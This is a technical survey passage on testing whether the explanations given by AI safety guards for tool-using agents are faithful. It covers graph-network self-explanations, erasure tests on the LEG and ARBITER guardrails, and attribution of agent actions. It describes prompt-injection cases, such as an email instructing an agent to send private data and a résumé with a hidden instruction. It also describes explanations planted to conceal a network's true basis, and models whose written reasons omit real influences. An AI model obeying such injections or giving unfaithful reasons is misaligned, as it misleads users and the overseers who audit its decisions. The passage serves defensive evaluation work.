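Some graph neural networks produce their own explanations. One part selects a subgraph, and a second part calculates the score from that subgraph alone. This seems to guarantee that the explanation is faithful, since the score can't depend on anything the first part left out.

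*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the explanations a graph neural network (GNN) produces can be completely unrelated to how the network reaches its answer. Many such networks can produce unrelated explanations and still be as accurate as possible, and most faithfulness measures can fail to detect this.

This could happen in a hypothetical guard with two parts. The first part examines the whole session and detects confidential text about to be emailed to an outsider. It then selects a harmless time-of-day node instead of the text. It does this only in dangerous sessions, so the second part learns to block whenever it receives that node. The second part still blocks when the time node is its only input, and it stops blocking when that node is withheld. An operator would read that the guard blocked the email because of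 the time, and the usual two runs would seem to confirm it.

An attacker can plant explanations like this to hide that a network uses a sensitive attribute, but they also arise in ordinary training. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues propose a measure that reliably marked them as unfaithful in both situations. Until such checks are common, a built-in explanation needs at least as much testing as one calculated afterwards. For the invented guard, a tester could remove the confidential text from the session before the first part runs. If the guard no longer blocks the call at the same time of day, the explanation gave the wrong cause.

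A subgraph can also reproduce the verdict but reveal little about how the guard decides. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) finds that explanations consisting of a subgraph on which the network gives the same answer can fail to distinguish one classifier from another. This is likely when a block depends on something missing. Suppose one guard blocks every email that the user hasn't confirmed, and another blocks every email. For an unconfirmed email, the email's own node is enough to make either guard block, so both would get the same explanation. That explanation can't show the missing confirmation, because a subgraph contains only what is in the session. The remedy is to test additions as well as removals, for example by adding a confirmation step and checking whether the email passes.

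### Explanations that change on repetition

Running the explanation method again on the same session with a different random start can expose an unstable explanation. Proszewska and Siddharth measured how much the resulting subgraphs overlap and found low consistency in all the pattern-based networks they tested, especially on real data. For the blocked email, one run might cite the report and the next the web page. If either was enough to cause the block, both explanations would be correct but incomplete. The simplest remedy is to repeat the method several times, show the evidence that recurs and report how much the runs overlapped.

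The other kind of test applies to networks that select their own subgraph. A tester gives the selected subgraph back to the network and asks for a new explanation. If the subgraph contains what the network relied on, the network should select it again. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies why it often doesn't. When the network weakens the edges it rates as unimportant, the nodes around them receive different messages. Each edge's importance depends on those nodes, so it can change too. In the paper's tests, the edges that determined a graph's class mostly kept their importance, and the changes were mainly among irrelevant edges.

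Tai and colleagues turn this into a correction, which lowers an edge's importance in proportion to how much it changed:

new importance = first importance × (1 − η × change)

The result can't go below zero, and the tester chooses η to set the strength of the correction. Suppose the edge from the report to the summary scores 0.90 both times, while an edge from an unrelated calendar lookup scores 0.95 and then 0.45. The calendar edge ranks first in the original explanation. With η set to 1, its score falls to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and the report edge moves ahead of it. The correction needs one more run of the network and adds about 4% to 6% to the computation.

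They also found that too much pressure for short explanations makes the problem worse. In one experiment, the network was right 95% to 97% of the time under weak pressure. Under the strongest pressure, it was right 81% of the time, and even the important edges became unstable. A stable edge may still not be one the network used, so this correction doesn't replace the tests of necessity and sufficiency.

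### Testing for real causes in the data

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a different kind of test. If an explanation identifies the true cause of an outcome, a new network that concentrates on that cause should also work on unfamiliar data. They train one network normally and another with a penalty for using anything the explanation calls irrelevant. Then they compare both on data that differ from the training set, for example heavier molecules than any it contained:

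explanation generalization score = (accuracy of the guided network − accuracy of the normal one) / accuracy of the normal one × 100%

If the normal network is right 60% of the time on the unfamiliar data and the guided one is right 66% of the time, the score is 10%. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models this way, using two artificial and two molecular datasets, four types of network and eight explanation methods.

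A faithful explanation of a bad guard would score poorly on this test. Suppose a guard blocks emails mainly because they come late in long sessions. An explanation that cites the session's length is faithful, but a new guard that relied on length would probably fail at another company. The score would help a developer decide what information the next guard should use, but an operator couldn't use it to check whether the current guard's explanation is true.

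### Measured explanations for an intrusion detector

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025), a student project on intrusion detection, is the closest example to a guard with measured graph explanations. It explains alerts from KAIROS, a system that records a computer's activity as a graph of processes, files and network connections. KAIROS uses a graph neural network to predict the type of each event from what came before, and treats a large prediction error as a sign of unusual activity. It adds up the errors over 15-minute windows and raises an alert when suspicious windows form a sequence. KAIROS does not stop events in advance, so the explanations help people investigate an alert rather than decide whether to release a call.

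PROVEX runs three explanation methods after the alert:

- GraphMask looks for a few edges that reproduce the high scores of the 25 most unusual events in a window.
- GNNExplainer examines the events around each suspicious process or file, up to 20 per window.
- VA-TGExplainer learns a range of possible explanations instead of a single one, because several different subgraphs may account for the same alert.

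Dhanuka and Rastogi tested it on a recorded attack from April 2018, in which a web server started a command shell that wrote a file and sent data to an outside address. They report a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15 for GNNExplainer. Comprehensiveness is their name for the necessity drop, so the high value is good. Their sufficiency is a gap, so the low value is also good. The two figures give a combined characterization score of 0.83.

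The paper also uses "sufficiency" in the opposite sense. It describes a high value as good, and its sample output lists a comprehensiveness of 0.94 and a sufficiency of 0.81. A reader who took the 0.81 as a gap, where lower is better, would reject what is probably a good explanation.

A separate test of GraphMask is easier to interpret. Dhanuka and Rastogi removed one edge at a time and ran the detector again:

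| Removed edge | Importance | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts the shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| Shell writes a library file | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| Shell sends data to an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Login service writes to a log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Scheduler writes a temporary file | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

Each of the top three edges was necessary for the alert, and the two low-ranked ones were not. The three large drops can't be shares of the score, because they add up to 171%. They overlap because the edges form one chain of events, so removing any of them also weakens the effect of the others. It would therefore be wrong to report that "78% of the score came from the web server starting the shell."

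The evidence is thin because it comes from one attack on one computer. The paper doesn't report the spread of the 0.82 and 0.15, the size of the explanations behind them, or a comparison with randomly chosen edges. Dhanuka and Rastogi noticed that small changes in the random starting point could produce different sets of edges, but they report no measure of stability. They also found that PROVEX faithfully explained some false alarms. After the attack, KAIROS flagged harmless but rare maintenance events, and the explanations identified the edges that KAIROS had treated as unusual.

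No security analysts took part in a formal study, although the researchers promise greater analyst trust in the paper's subtitle. They acknowledge that their claims about usefulness rest on feedback from colleagues and their own reading of the one attack. They also had not finished the planned dashboard. The fidelity figures therefore measure how well the explanations match the detector, not whether they would help an analyst decide better or faster.

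### What to report

Di Mauro and colleagues ask testers to state the kind of removal, the output they measured, the class they explained and whether they removed edges in one direction or both. A guard's operator and auditor also need the effect on the verdict and some protection against lucky results. For the toy email, a complete report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score explained | Risk score of 0.7 for the verdict "block"; the guard blocks above 0.5 |
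| Question | Would the guard have blocked the email without this evidence? |
| Cited evidence | Report text and web address, two of three inputs |
| Removal | Edges deleted and the mean recalculated; repeated with messages set to zero |
| Necessity drop | 0.4 with deletion, 0.6 with zeroing; higher is better |
| Sufficiency gap | −0.2 with deletion, 0.1 with zeroing; closer to zero is better |
| Effect on the verdict | Removing both lifts the block either way; removing one lifts it only with zeroing |
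| Other explanations of the same size | Drop of −0.2 with deletion, 0.4 with zeroing |
| Realistic replacement | With a team address the score is 0.433, and the email passes |
| Repeated runs | Same result each time, because the calculation uses no random numbers |

Comparing the explanation with others of the same size matters because removing any two inputs may lower a score. Here the cited pair does better than either alternative under both kinds of removal. In a real session with hundreds of edges, the tester could draw a few dozen random subgraphs of the same size and report how many did as well as the cited one.

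The tester also has to decide in advance how important an edge must be for the explanation to include it. In each experiment, Proszewska and Siddharth chose the cut-off that gave the best results on the measures they then reported, or the best overlap with the known answer where there was one. That is reasonable for comparing methods at their best, but an operator will see explanations made with a cut-off fixed beforehand.

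An average over all blocks can hide the cases where an operator most needs help. The tester should report mistaken blocks separately from correct ones, and give the share of blocks where removing the cited evidence didn't change the verdict. For each of those blocks, the system should search for a second cause before it shows the explanation. If it finds none, the message can still list the facts in the decision record, but it shouldn't say that any of them caused the block.

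## Finding the words and steps a text-reading guard relied on

A guard that reads a session as text can return its verdict with the phrases that supposedly determined it, which is called evidence marking. For the blocked email, the guard might mark the words "not for release outside the company" at the top of the report. The operator can confirm that the report contains those words, but the guard may have blocked the email for another reason. Two recent systems, LEG and ARBITER, mark evidence this way. Both filter the prompts that people send to a chatbot, and their developers didn't test them on tool calls.

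### A small model that labels every word

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LEG, a guardrail built on an encoder, which is a language model that turns each word into a list of numbers reflecting its context. Two small classifiers use these lists. One combines the lists for all the words to classify the prompt as safe or unsafe. The other labels each word safe or unsafe from its own list, and the words labelled unsafe are the explanation.

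Neither classifier receives the other's output. They share an encoder, which makes them more likely to use the same information, but the design doesn't make the verdict depend on the marked words.

The word classifier needed training examples, but existing datasets label only whole prompts, so Islam and Surdeanu used GPT-4o-mini to label the words. Language models tend to accept the premise of a question, a form of confirmation bias, so the researchers asked the model about each prompt twice, once why it was safe and once why it was unsafe. They kept the answers only if both agreed with the dataset's label, and then used only the words listed in both answers. For a prompt about hacking into an account to steal personal data, the first list was "hack into" and "steal personal data", and the second was "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". Because "account" was only in the second list,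 it didn't count as unsafe.

This produced word labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the dataset. The other prompts trained only the verdict. LEG's training also gives extra weight to mistakes on words that lean strongly towards one label. If a word appears 90 times in unsafe contexts and 10 times in safe ones, its lean is (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.8. The extra weight applies only when the word's label matches its usual label, so it applies to mistakes on "kill" in a question about killing a person but not in one about killing a computer process.

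Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG on three datasets. AEGIS2.0 includes attempts to trick chatbots, WildGuardMix combines several safety collections with real user queries, and ToxicChat contains real chatbot prompts, fewer than 7% of them unsafe. They report F1 scores from 0 to 100, and a model scores high only if it finds most of the unsafe items and raises few false alarms. For its verdicts, the largest LEG, with 304 million parameters, scored 87.5 on AEGIS2.0, 87.7 on WildGuardMix and 78.6 on ToxicChat. These scores are close to those of much larger guards, such as the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard, which scored 88.9 on WildGuardMix.

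The LEG paper compares how LEG marks words with a separate word classifier and with two methods, LIME and SHAP, that explain an ordinary prompt classifier's decision afterwards. LIME removes random words from the prompt 1,500 times and fits a simple model to the changes in the classifier's score. SHAP masks groups of words to estimate their Shapley values.

| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
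|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Separate word classifier | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |

These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels, so they show how plausible an explanation is rather than how faithful. LEG and the separate word classifier learned from such labels, while LIME and SHAP used them only to tune a cut-off. If the ordinary classifier relied on words that GPT-4o-mini didn't list, a faithful explanation of it would score badly. The table therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that explaining a classifier's decisions afterwards is less reliable.

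The labels only roughly match human judgement. One person marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each test set, and their agreement with GPT-4o-mini was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 to 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Many disagreements were over where a phrase ended, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone". LEG scored 66.1, 58.4 and 50.4 against the human labels. The two-question method still worked better than requiring three other language models to agree unanimously on each word. A LEG trained on those models' labels scored only 52.1, 40.6 and 26.7.

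### Weighing two readings of the prompt

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, replaced the encoder with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that writes text. Their guard, ARBITER, writes a short argument that the prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe. It compares the two, states which is stronger, and then outputs a label and a list of exact phrases from the prompt. The developers wanted to stop the model from settling on one reading too early, which matters most for ambiguous prompts.

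The same base model wrote the arguments used for training, so ARBITER didn't need a larger model as a teacher. Its phrases, however, come from the word labels made for LEG. Training averages the errors separately for each part of the output, and gives the label and the phrases ten times the weight of the arguments. Otherwise the one-word label would hardly count next to the long arguments.

Islam and colleagues criticize LEG for predicting a label directly, which may not be enough when a prompt's intent is unclear, and for using an encoder that limits how accurately it can mark words. The results support the second criticism mainly when the training and test prompts came from different datasets. ARBITER did better than LEG in five of those six comparisons. Its largest lead was 62.7 to 38.1, after training on ToxicChat and testing on WildGuardMix, where LEG also did worse than the separate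 word classifier (47.9). When the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, ARBITER's phrases scored 76.4 on AEGIS2.0, below LEG's 79.6, and slightly higher than LEG's on WildGuardMix (78.1) and ToxicChat (66.7).

ARBITER's verdicts scored 87.2, 89.1 and 82.3 on the three datasets, within about half a point of the strongest rival on each. ARBITER is much slower than the largest LEG, taking 0.66 seconds per prompt compared with about 0.015 on the same type of processor.

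It isn't clear how much the opposed arguments improve the phrases ARBITER marks. A version trained without the arguments or the special weighting marked phrases slightly better than ARBITER on WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, but two points worse on AEGIS2.0. ARBITER scored higher on every unfamiliar dataset, by 0.04 to 5.2 points.

ARBITER writes the list of phrases after the label, so the list can't have influenced the verdict, though it may still include words that did. It writes the arguments before the label, but two annotators who read 200 of them found that the comparison matched the final label only about 85% of the time. An operator reading the arguments would therefore sometimes find a case for the opposite verdict.

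### Deleting the marked words

Both teams tested faithfulness by removing the marked words and running the guard again, a method known as an erasure test. Islam and Surdeanu masked the one, two or three words that LEG had labelled unsafe with the most confidence, then measured the F1 score of LEG's verdicts. Islam and colleagues deleted the phrases ARBITER had marked, then measured the probability it gave to "unsafe". The table shows the results when the training and test prompts came from the same dataset.

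| Dataset | LEG's F1, before and after masking three words | ARBITER's unsafe probability, before and after deleting every phrase |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 → 37.8 | 0.99 → 0.19 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 → 77.7 | 0.99 → 0.56 |
| ToxicChat | 79.8 → 56.8 | 0.99 → 0.43 |

On AEGIS2.0, the marked words clearly mattered. Masking a single word lowered LEG's score from 87.8 to 66.1. The results on WildGuardMix are much weaker. LEG's F1 of 77.7 after its three top words were masked is possible only if it still caught at least 63% of the unsafe prompts, so most of them stayed blocked. ARBITER also still leaned towards "unsafe" on average after every phrase it had cited was removed. Those prompts may have contained other evidence that the guards didn't mark, or the marked words may have mattered less.

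Neither paper reports the effect of removing the same number of unmarked words. Masking a random word would probably not have lowered LEG's score by 22 points on AEGIS2.0. On WildGuardMix, masking the top word lowered it by only four points, and without a comparison we can't tell how much of that drop came from damaging the sentence. Islam and colleagues tested only unsafe prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged, so their results don't cover mistaken blocks.

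### An erasure test on the blocked email

Suppose a guard reads the user's request, the report, the web page and the proposed call as one text. It blocks anything with a risk score above 0.5, gives the email a score of 0.92, and marks the six words "not for release outside the company". The tester deletes those words and runs the guard again. Then the tester restores them, deletes six consecutive unmarked words elsewhere, and repeats this with 20 different passages.

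| Deleted text | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | Block |
| The marked phrase | 0.31 | Allow |
| Six unmarked words, average of 20 runs | 0.90 | Block |
| Six unmarked words, lowest of 20 runs | 0.84 | Block |

Deleting the marked phrase lowered the score by 0.61, and deleting a control phrase never lowered it by more than 0.08. If the marked phrase were no more important than a random one, it would have had the largest effect of the 21 phrases only about 5% of the time. This is good evidence that the guard relied on it. The controls should also be similar kinds of text to the marked phrase. Deleting "in the second half of the" is a weak comparison for deleting a warning, so the tester should include other headings, names and instructions.

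Other results would lead to different conclusions:

| Marked phrase deleted | Unmarked phrases deleted | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls a lot | Score falls about as much | The guard may react to any gap in the text |
| Score barely changes | Score barely changes | The marked phrase didn't matter, or another reason was enough without it |
| Score barely changes | One passage lowers it a lot | The guard relied on something it didn't mark |

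In the second row, an overdetermined block can mislead the tester. Suppose the guard also treats any recipient found on a web page as sufficient reason to block, but still marks only the warning in the report. Deleting the warning alone lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.90, and deleting only the line with the address from the web page lowers it to 0.89. Deleting both lowers it to 0.31. A tester who deleted only the marked phrase would call the explanation false, when it was true but incomplete. Deleting passages in pairs would reveal this, as would adding the warning to the record of a harmless email.

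Deleting words can also reverse the meaning of a text. If a guard like LEG marked only the word "not" in "not for release outside the company", deleting it would turn the warning into permission. The score might then fall because of the new permission rather than the missing warning. Replacing the whole notice with a neutral heading of the same length avoids this problem.

### What led the agent to act

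The same idea can identify what influenced the agent instead of the guard. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds the important steps in a session and then the important sentences within them. *AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adds this method to a guard that reviews whole sessions. That guard is the predecessor of AgentDoG 1.5, the model with the operator dashboard.

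The first stage replays the session one step at a time. After each step, a language model calculates how likely the agent's eventual action is, given everything so far:

gain from a step = log(probability after the step) − log(probability before it)

For the email, the action is choosing Ruiz's address as the recipient. Suppose its probability is 0.001 after the user's request, 0.002 after the report and 0.4 after the web page. The gain in log probability, using natural logarithms, is 0.7 for the report and 5.3 for the web page, so the web page led the agent to choose the address.

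The second stage scores each sentence in the important steps by adding two quantities, the drop and the hold. The drop, a form of necessity, is how much the log probability falls when the sentence is removed. The hold, which measures sufficiency, is the log probability with only that sentence minus the log probability with the full text up to that step. Suppose removing the line with Ruiz's address lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.002, and keeping only that line gives 0.3. Its drop is 5.3 and its hold is −0.3, for a total of 5.0. A line about the project's start date might have a drop of 0.05 and a hold of −6.0, so it would rank far lower.

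The first stage depends on the order of events. If the agent had seen the same address on an earlier page, that page would get most of the gain and the later one almost none, even if either page alone would have been enough.

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight sessions they constructed. In one, a user asked an assistant to read an email about a project, and the email contained an injected instruction to send private address data to an outsider. The method ranked the email's text as the most important step and the injected instruction as the most important sentence. In all eight sessions, five annotators marked the sentences they thought had influenced the agent, and the researchers kept only those that all five had chosen. The top-ranked sentence was one of these 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for the simpler method of removing one sentence at a time. With so few sessions,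 these percentages probably mean 15 and 13 passages out of 16. They also measure agreement with the annotators, who didn't know what had actually influenced the agent.

*AgentDoG* adds three case studies but gives no accuracy figures for the method. In the first, a job applicant hid an instruction in a résumé, stating that automated validation had succeeded, and the agent scheduled an interview. The method gave this instruction the highest score. In the second, an agent recommended buying a company's shares after reading a sarcastic customer comment. The method gave high scores to "Absolute genius" and "Fantastic update" and much lower scores to the complaint about paying more for fewer features, which suggests that the agent took the sarcasm literally.

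The third case compares AgentDoG with the model it was trained from. A user asked an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei, and the contact list had three people with that name. The agent assumed the user meant a coworker and paid him. Both models ranked the same two earlier steps highest. AgentDoG ranked the agent's assumption third, while the original model ranked the payment system's success message third. *AgentDoG* presents this as a sign that safety training improves attribution.

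But the success message is listed among the possible causes, so the action under study must have come after it. That action was the agent's closing statement that it had sent the money, not the payment itself, and a success message is a sensible reason for such a statement. The original model also gave both disputed steps negative scores, meaning neither made the statement more likely. One case chosen by the developers would be weak evidence of an improvement anyway, because readers can't tell how many other cases came out differently.

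Using the guard's model for these calculations creates another problem if the agent runs on a different model. The scores then show what would have led the guard's model to take the action, but the agent may have responded to something else. Qian and colleagues ran the method on the same Llama model that had acted as the agent, so the probabilities were the agent's own. The *AgentDoG* cases instead use a 4-billion-parameter version of the guard.

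Even a perfect result would explain why the agent acted, not why the guard blocked the call, and the two can have different answers for the same email. Suppose the tester fixes the proposed call and reveals the session step by step to the guard from the erasure test, as it was before the extra rule about web addresses:

| Text revealed so far | Probability that the agent chooses Ruiz | Guard's risk score for the call |
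|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Request and report | 0.002 | 0.90 |
| Request, report and web page | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The web page led the agent to choose Ruiz, but the report led the guard to block the email. An operator who was told that the web page caused the block might remove the address from the page and expect the guard to allow the next such email. A developer could use the same method to explain the guard's decision by replacing the probability of the agent's action with the guard's score for its verdict. Qian and colleagues mention that other scores could replace the probability, including one that rates whether an action is appropriate, but they leave this for later work.

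Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of attribution in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, using more than 1,300 sessions in which an agent completed a task, did something unsafe or refused. A language model helped to label the main cause in each session, and people reviewed the labels. The researchers tried both the step-by-step gain and removing one component at a time, and performance varied substantially between types of session. Each session has exactly one labelled main cause, although some of the unsafe ones also list contributing steps. If two causes were each sufficient, a method that ranked the unlabelled one first would lose points for a correct answer. The refusals are also the agent's own, so the benchmark doesn't test explanations of a separate guard.

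### Moving from prompts to tool calls

The verdicts of LEG and ARBITER would need retesting on tool calls before their explanations could be useful, because guards trained on prompts often do badly on agent sessions. On ATBench, a set of 500 sessions from the laboratory behind AgentDoG, Llama Guard 3 caught 6.8% of the unsafe sessions and Qwen3-Guard caught 10.8%. PolyGuard, also trained on prompts, caught 87.6% but raised many false alarms. AgentDoG, which had the advantage of training on agent sessions, caught 95.6%. LEG and ARBITER weren't among the guards tested.

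The word labels would have to change too. In the prompts that LEG and ARBITER learned from, a phrase such as "steal personal data" is alarming by itself. The address "ruiz@northfield.example" is unsafe only because it doesn't match the user's request, so the guard would have to mark both the address and the request and show how they are connected. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* offers a possible format, which links each argument's value to the fact in the request or the session from which it can be derived. If no such fact exists, there is nothing to highlight, and the explanation has to state that a source is missing.

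Some of the evidence may not be text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that guards for tool-using agents must also check the state of the system and the effects of an action. For example, a guard might block an email because the recipient's account was created that morning. A marked phrase could explain that block only if the record given to the guard included the account's age.

An erasure test on these records would need a few changes:

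- The address appears both on the web page and in the call, so the tester has to decide whether to change one copy or both. Changing only the page tests whether the source mattered, and changing both tests the address itself.
- Long sessions limit which methods are practical. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, a method based on gradients ran out of memory on the longer cases.
- The test set should include mistaken blocks, such as an email to a contractor who is entitled to the report. If deleting the marked phrase lifts such a block and the controls don't, the operator knows which text misled the guard.

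## Testing whether a guard's written reason drove its verdict

LEG and ARBITER mark phrases that appear in the input, so a tester can delete a phrase and run the guard again. Many language-model guards write a sentence or a paragraph instead. For the blocked email, the written reason might be "the recipient is not a member of the project team". Deleting words from the session may not test that claim. The tester has to change the fact, the reasoning or the rule it relies on, and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers developed these tests on question answering, legal cases and similar tasks, and none of the causal results below come from a guard for tool calls.

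### How a reason and a verdict come apart

A guard's verdict may be determined before it writes its reason. This is certain if the guard outputs its label first, as ARBITER does before it lists its phrases. It can also happen when the guard writes its reason first, since what the model computed while reading the session may already determine the verdict.

A reason can also leave out something that affected the verdict. Suppose a guard blocks emails more often in long sessions. It could still write, correctly, that the recipient isn't on the team, and never mention the session's length. A guard may also cite a rule it didn't apply. It could write "clause 4.2 forbids sending confidential material to outside recipients" whether it compared the email with clause 4.2 or blocked the email on a general impression and then picked a clause that fitted.

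Training may do little to make a guard's written reasons drive its verdict. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 4 billion parameters that checks tool calls before they run. The guard writes an analysis of four to seven sentences, then a verdict and a risk type. On AgentDojo, it reduced the rate of successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2% without lowering task success. GPT-5.4 was given the correct verdict and risk type for each training example and wrote a response to match, so the guard learned to write reasons that suit a verdict. A later stage of training rewarded it only for the right verdict and risk type, whether or not its reasons led to them. The reasons may still drive the verdict, because the guard writes them first, but only a test can show whether they do.

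Most such tests come from two 2023 papers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues added hints and biases to a model's input. The model's answers followed them, but its step-by-step reasoning didn't mention them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the reasoning to see whether the answer would change, and found that models can commit to an answer before they write the reasoning meant to support it. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer reasoning models. According to a summary in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), those models also seldom mentioned the hints, even when the hints had clearly influenced their answers.

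### Changing the cited fact

The most direct test makes the cited fact untrue and leaves everything else alone:

1. Collect blocks whose written reason cites a specific fact.
2. Edit the session so that the fact no longer holds. For the email, the user's request could name Ruiz as a member of the project team.
3. Run the guard again and record whether it still blocks the call.
4. Restore the session, make a similar edit to a fact that the reason doesn't cite, such as the project's start date, and run the guard once more.

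The edit to an uncited fact is a control, because almost any change to the input will change some verdicts. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked five language models about legal cases, then reworded the question without changing its meaning. Between 14% and 23% of the verdicts changed.

Suppose a tester applies both edits to 100 blocks. Editing the cited fact lifts 60 of them, and editing an uncited fact lifts 25:

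| | Uncited edit lifts the block | Uncited edit doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited edit lifts the block | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Cited edit doesn't | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The result of this test is the difference of 35 percentage points, not the 60%. If the written reasons had nothing to do with the verdicts, the cited facts would matter no more than the others, and both edits would lift about the same number of blocks. The 35 points come from the 40 blocks that only the cited edit lifted, minus the five that only the uncited edit lifted. The 95% confidence interval is about 24 to 46 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

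The difference is an average over all the blocks, so it doesn't mean that 35% of the reasons are faithful. The 20 blocks that either edit lifted are hard to interpret, because the guard may be unstable or the uncited fact may be a real cause that the reason left out. Running the unedited call several times would help tell these apart, since an unstable guard will sometimes change its verdict without any edit.

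The 40 blocks that remained after the cited edit don't show whether the guard's written reasons drove them, because some may be overdetermined. If the guard also blocks any address that came from a web page, the email to Ruiz stays blocked after the edit puts him on the team, whether or not the guard considered his team membership. The tester can distinguish these cases by putting only the cited fact into an otherwise harmless email, as with other overdetermined blocks.

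The new reason is also worth reading after each edit. If the guard still writes that Ruiz isn't on the team after the request has been edited to name him as a member, the reason doesn't reflect the session. Sadhu and colleagues describe a related test, FACET (Jambula, 2026), which edits the facts of US injury cases and checks whether a model changes the factors it credits for its decision. The model did this for moderately typical factors but not for highly typical ones. If guards behave the same way, their reasons would be least reliable about the most familiar warning signs, such as an outside address.

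### Planting an irrelevant cue

Editing a cited fact can show that it mattered, but can't reveal an influence that the reason never mentions. To look for one, the tester adds a cue that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a line in the session record stating that the session was selected for a routine audit. The tester then compares both the verdict and the reason with those from the original session:

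| | Reason mentions the cue | Reason doesn't mention the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | The cue probably had an influence, and the reason discloses it | The reason probably omits an influence |
| Verdict stays the same | The reason may cite something that made no difference | The test found no influence |

This test also needs a control, because adding any line would change some verdicts. The tester can add a neutral line of the same length and subtract the changes it causes.

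Tapwal and colleagues planted cues for language models that judge summaries. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to choose the better of two summaries or declare a tie. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The researchers attached labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method that copies sentences from the document. The judges saw the summaries in five conditions:

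- without labels;
- with the labels treated as true;
- with those labels swapped;
- with a credible but meaningless badge;
- with swapped labels, followed by the true ones.

In the last condition, the judges changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time after seeing the true labels. Evidence that the earlier information was wrong may have caused some of those changes, largely regardless of the labels' content, and none of the five conditions controls for this. The study also measured changes in verdicts and wording but not how often a judge failed to mention the label, so a tester would have to add that count when testing a guard.

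In another experiment, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, which shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift grew to 9 to 14 points when the judges first had to reason about accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Asking a guard for a longer or more structured reason may therefore not make it less vulnerable to irrelevant cues.

The judge changed its verdict less often under a different procedure, in which it first wrote notes quoting the texts, could not edit them afterwards, and had to score the summaries from the notes alone. Seeing the true labels changed its verdict only 5% to 22% of the time. However, judges using this procedure declared a tie in 82% to 94% of the comparisons without labels, while the ordinary judges almost never did. The ordinary judges had picked a winner from two equal texts, so it isn't surprising that they changed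 their verdicts more often. The paper gives no confidence intervals for any of these results.

A guard could work similarly, with one step that lists the relevant facts with links to their sources and another that decides from that list alone. A hidden influence could still affect which facts the guard selects, as with graph networks that select their own subgraph. In the study, the labels were visible to the judge while it wrote its notes.

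### Sensitive tool names as a suspected influence

Zheng and colleagues concluded from an error analysis that StepGuard can give too much weight to the identity of a sensitive tool, which suggests testing that cue. They sorted by hand all 575 mistakes the guard made on their benchmarks. In 307 of them, the guard had flagged something harmless, and 134 of those (43.6%) were legitimate uses of sensitive tools.

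That is a reasonable hypothesis, but sorting errors into categories doesn't reveal their causes. The 43.6% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the harmless cases involved a sensitive tool. If about 44% did, a guard that ignored tool names would produce the same result. The developers had already tried to prevent the problem by including harmless uses of the same tools in the training data, which raised the guard's F1 score on one benchmark from 69.2 to 75.2.

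Renaming tools would test the hypothesis directly. The tester takes legitimate calls that StepGuard blocked and replaces a name such as "shell_command" with a neutral one, in both the tool list and the call. The tool's description and the arguments stay the same, so the guard can still determine what the call does. As a control, the tester renames an ordinary tool in the same session. In the reverse test, the tester gives an ordinary tool a sensitive name and checks whether the guard starts to block harmless calls.

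If switching to neutral names removes many more blocks than the control does, the name affected the verdicts. The tester can then check whether the written analyses mentioned it. StepGuard is instructed to discuss evidence, intent, consequences and the decision, so an analysis could cover all four without mentioning that the name changed the verdict.

Another 79 of the false alarms (25.7%) involved suspicious content that the agent had handled safely. A tester could examine these by removing the suspicious content and leaving the agent's actions unchanged.

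### Altering the reasoning

If a guard writes its analysis before its verdict, a tester can alter the analysis and let the guard continue from there. Han and colleagues use this test in RFEval. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model finish.

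They call the answer that a piece of text supports its stance, and count the model as faithful on a problem only if three conditions hold:

- **Consistency of the original output:** the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all have the same stance, or a later part identifies what was wrong with an earlier one.
- **Consistency of the altered output:** the same is true when the inserted argument is included.
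- **Causal influence:** the inserted argument changes the stance of either the model's later reasoning or its answer.

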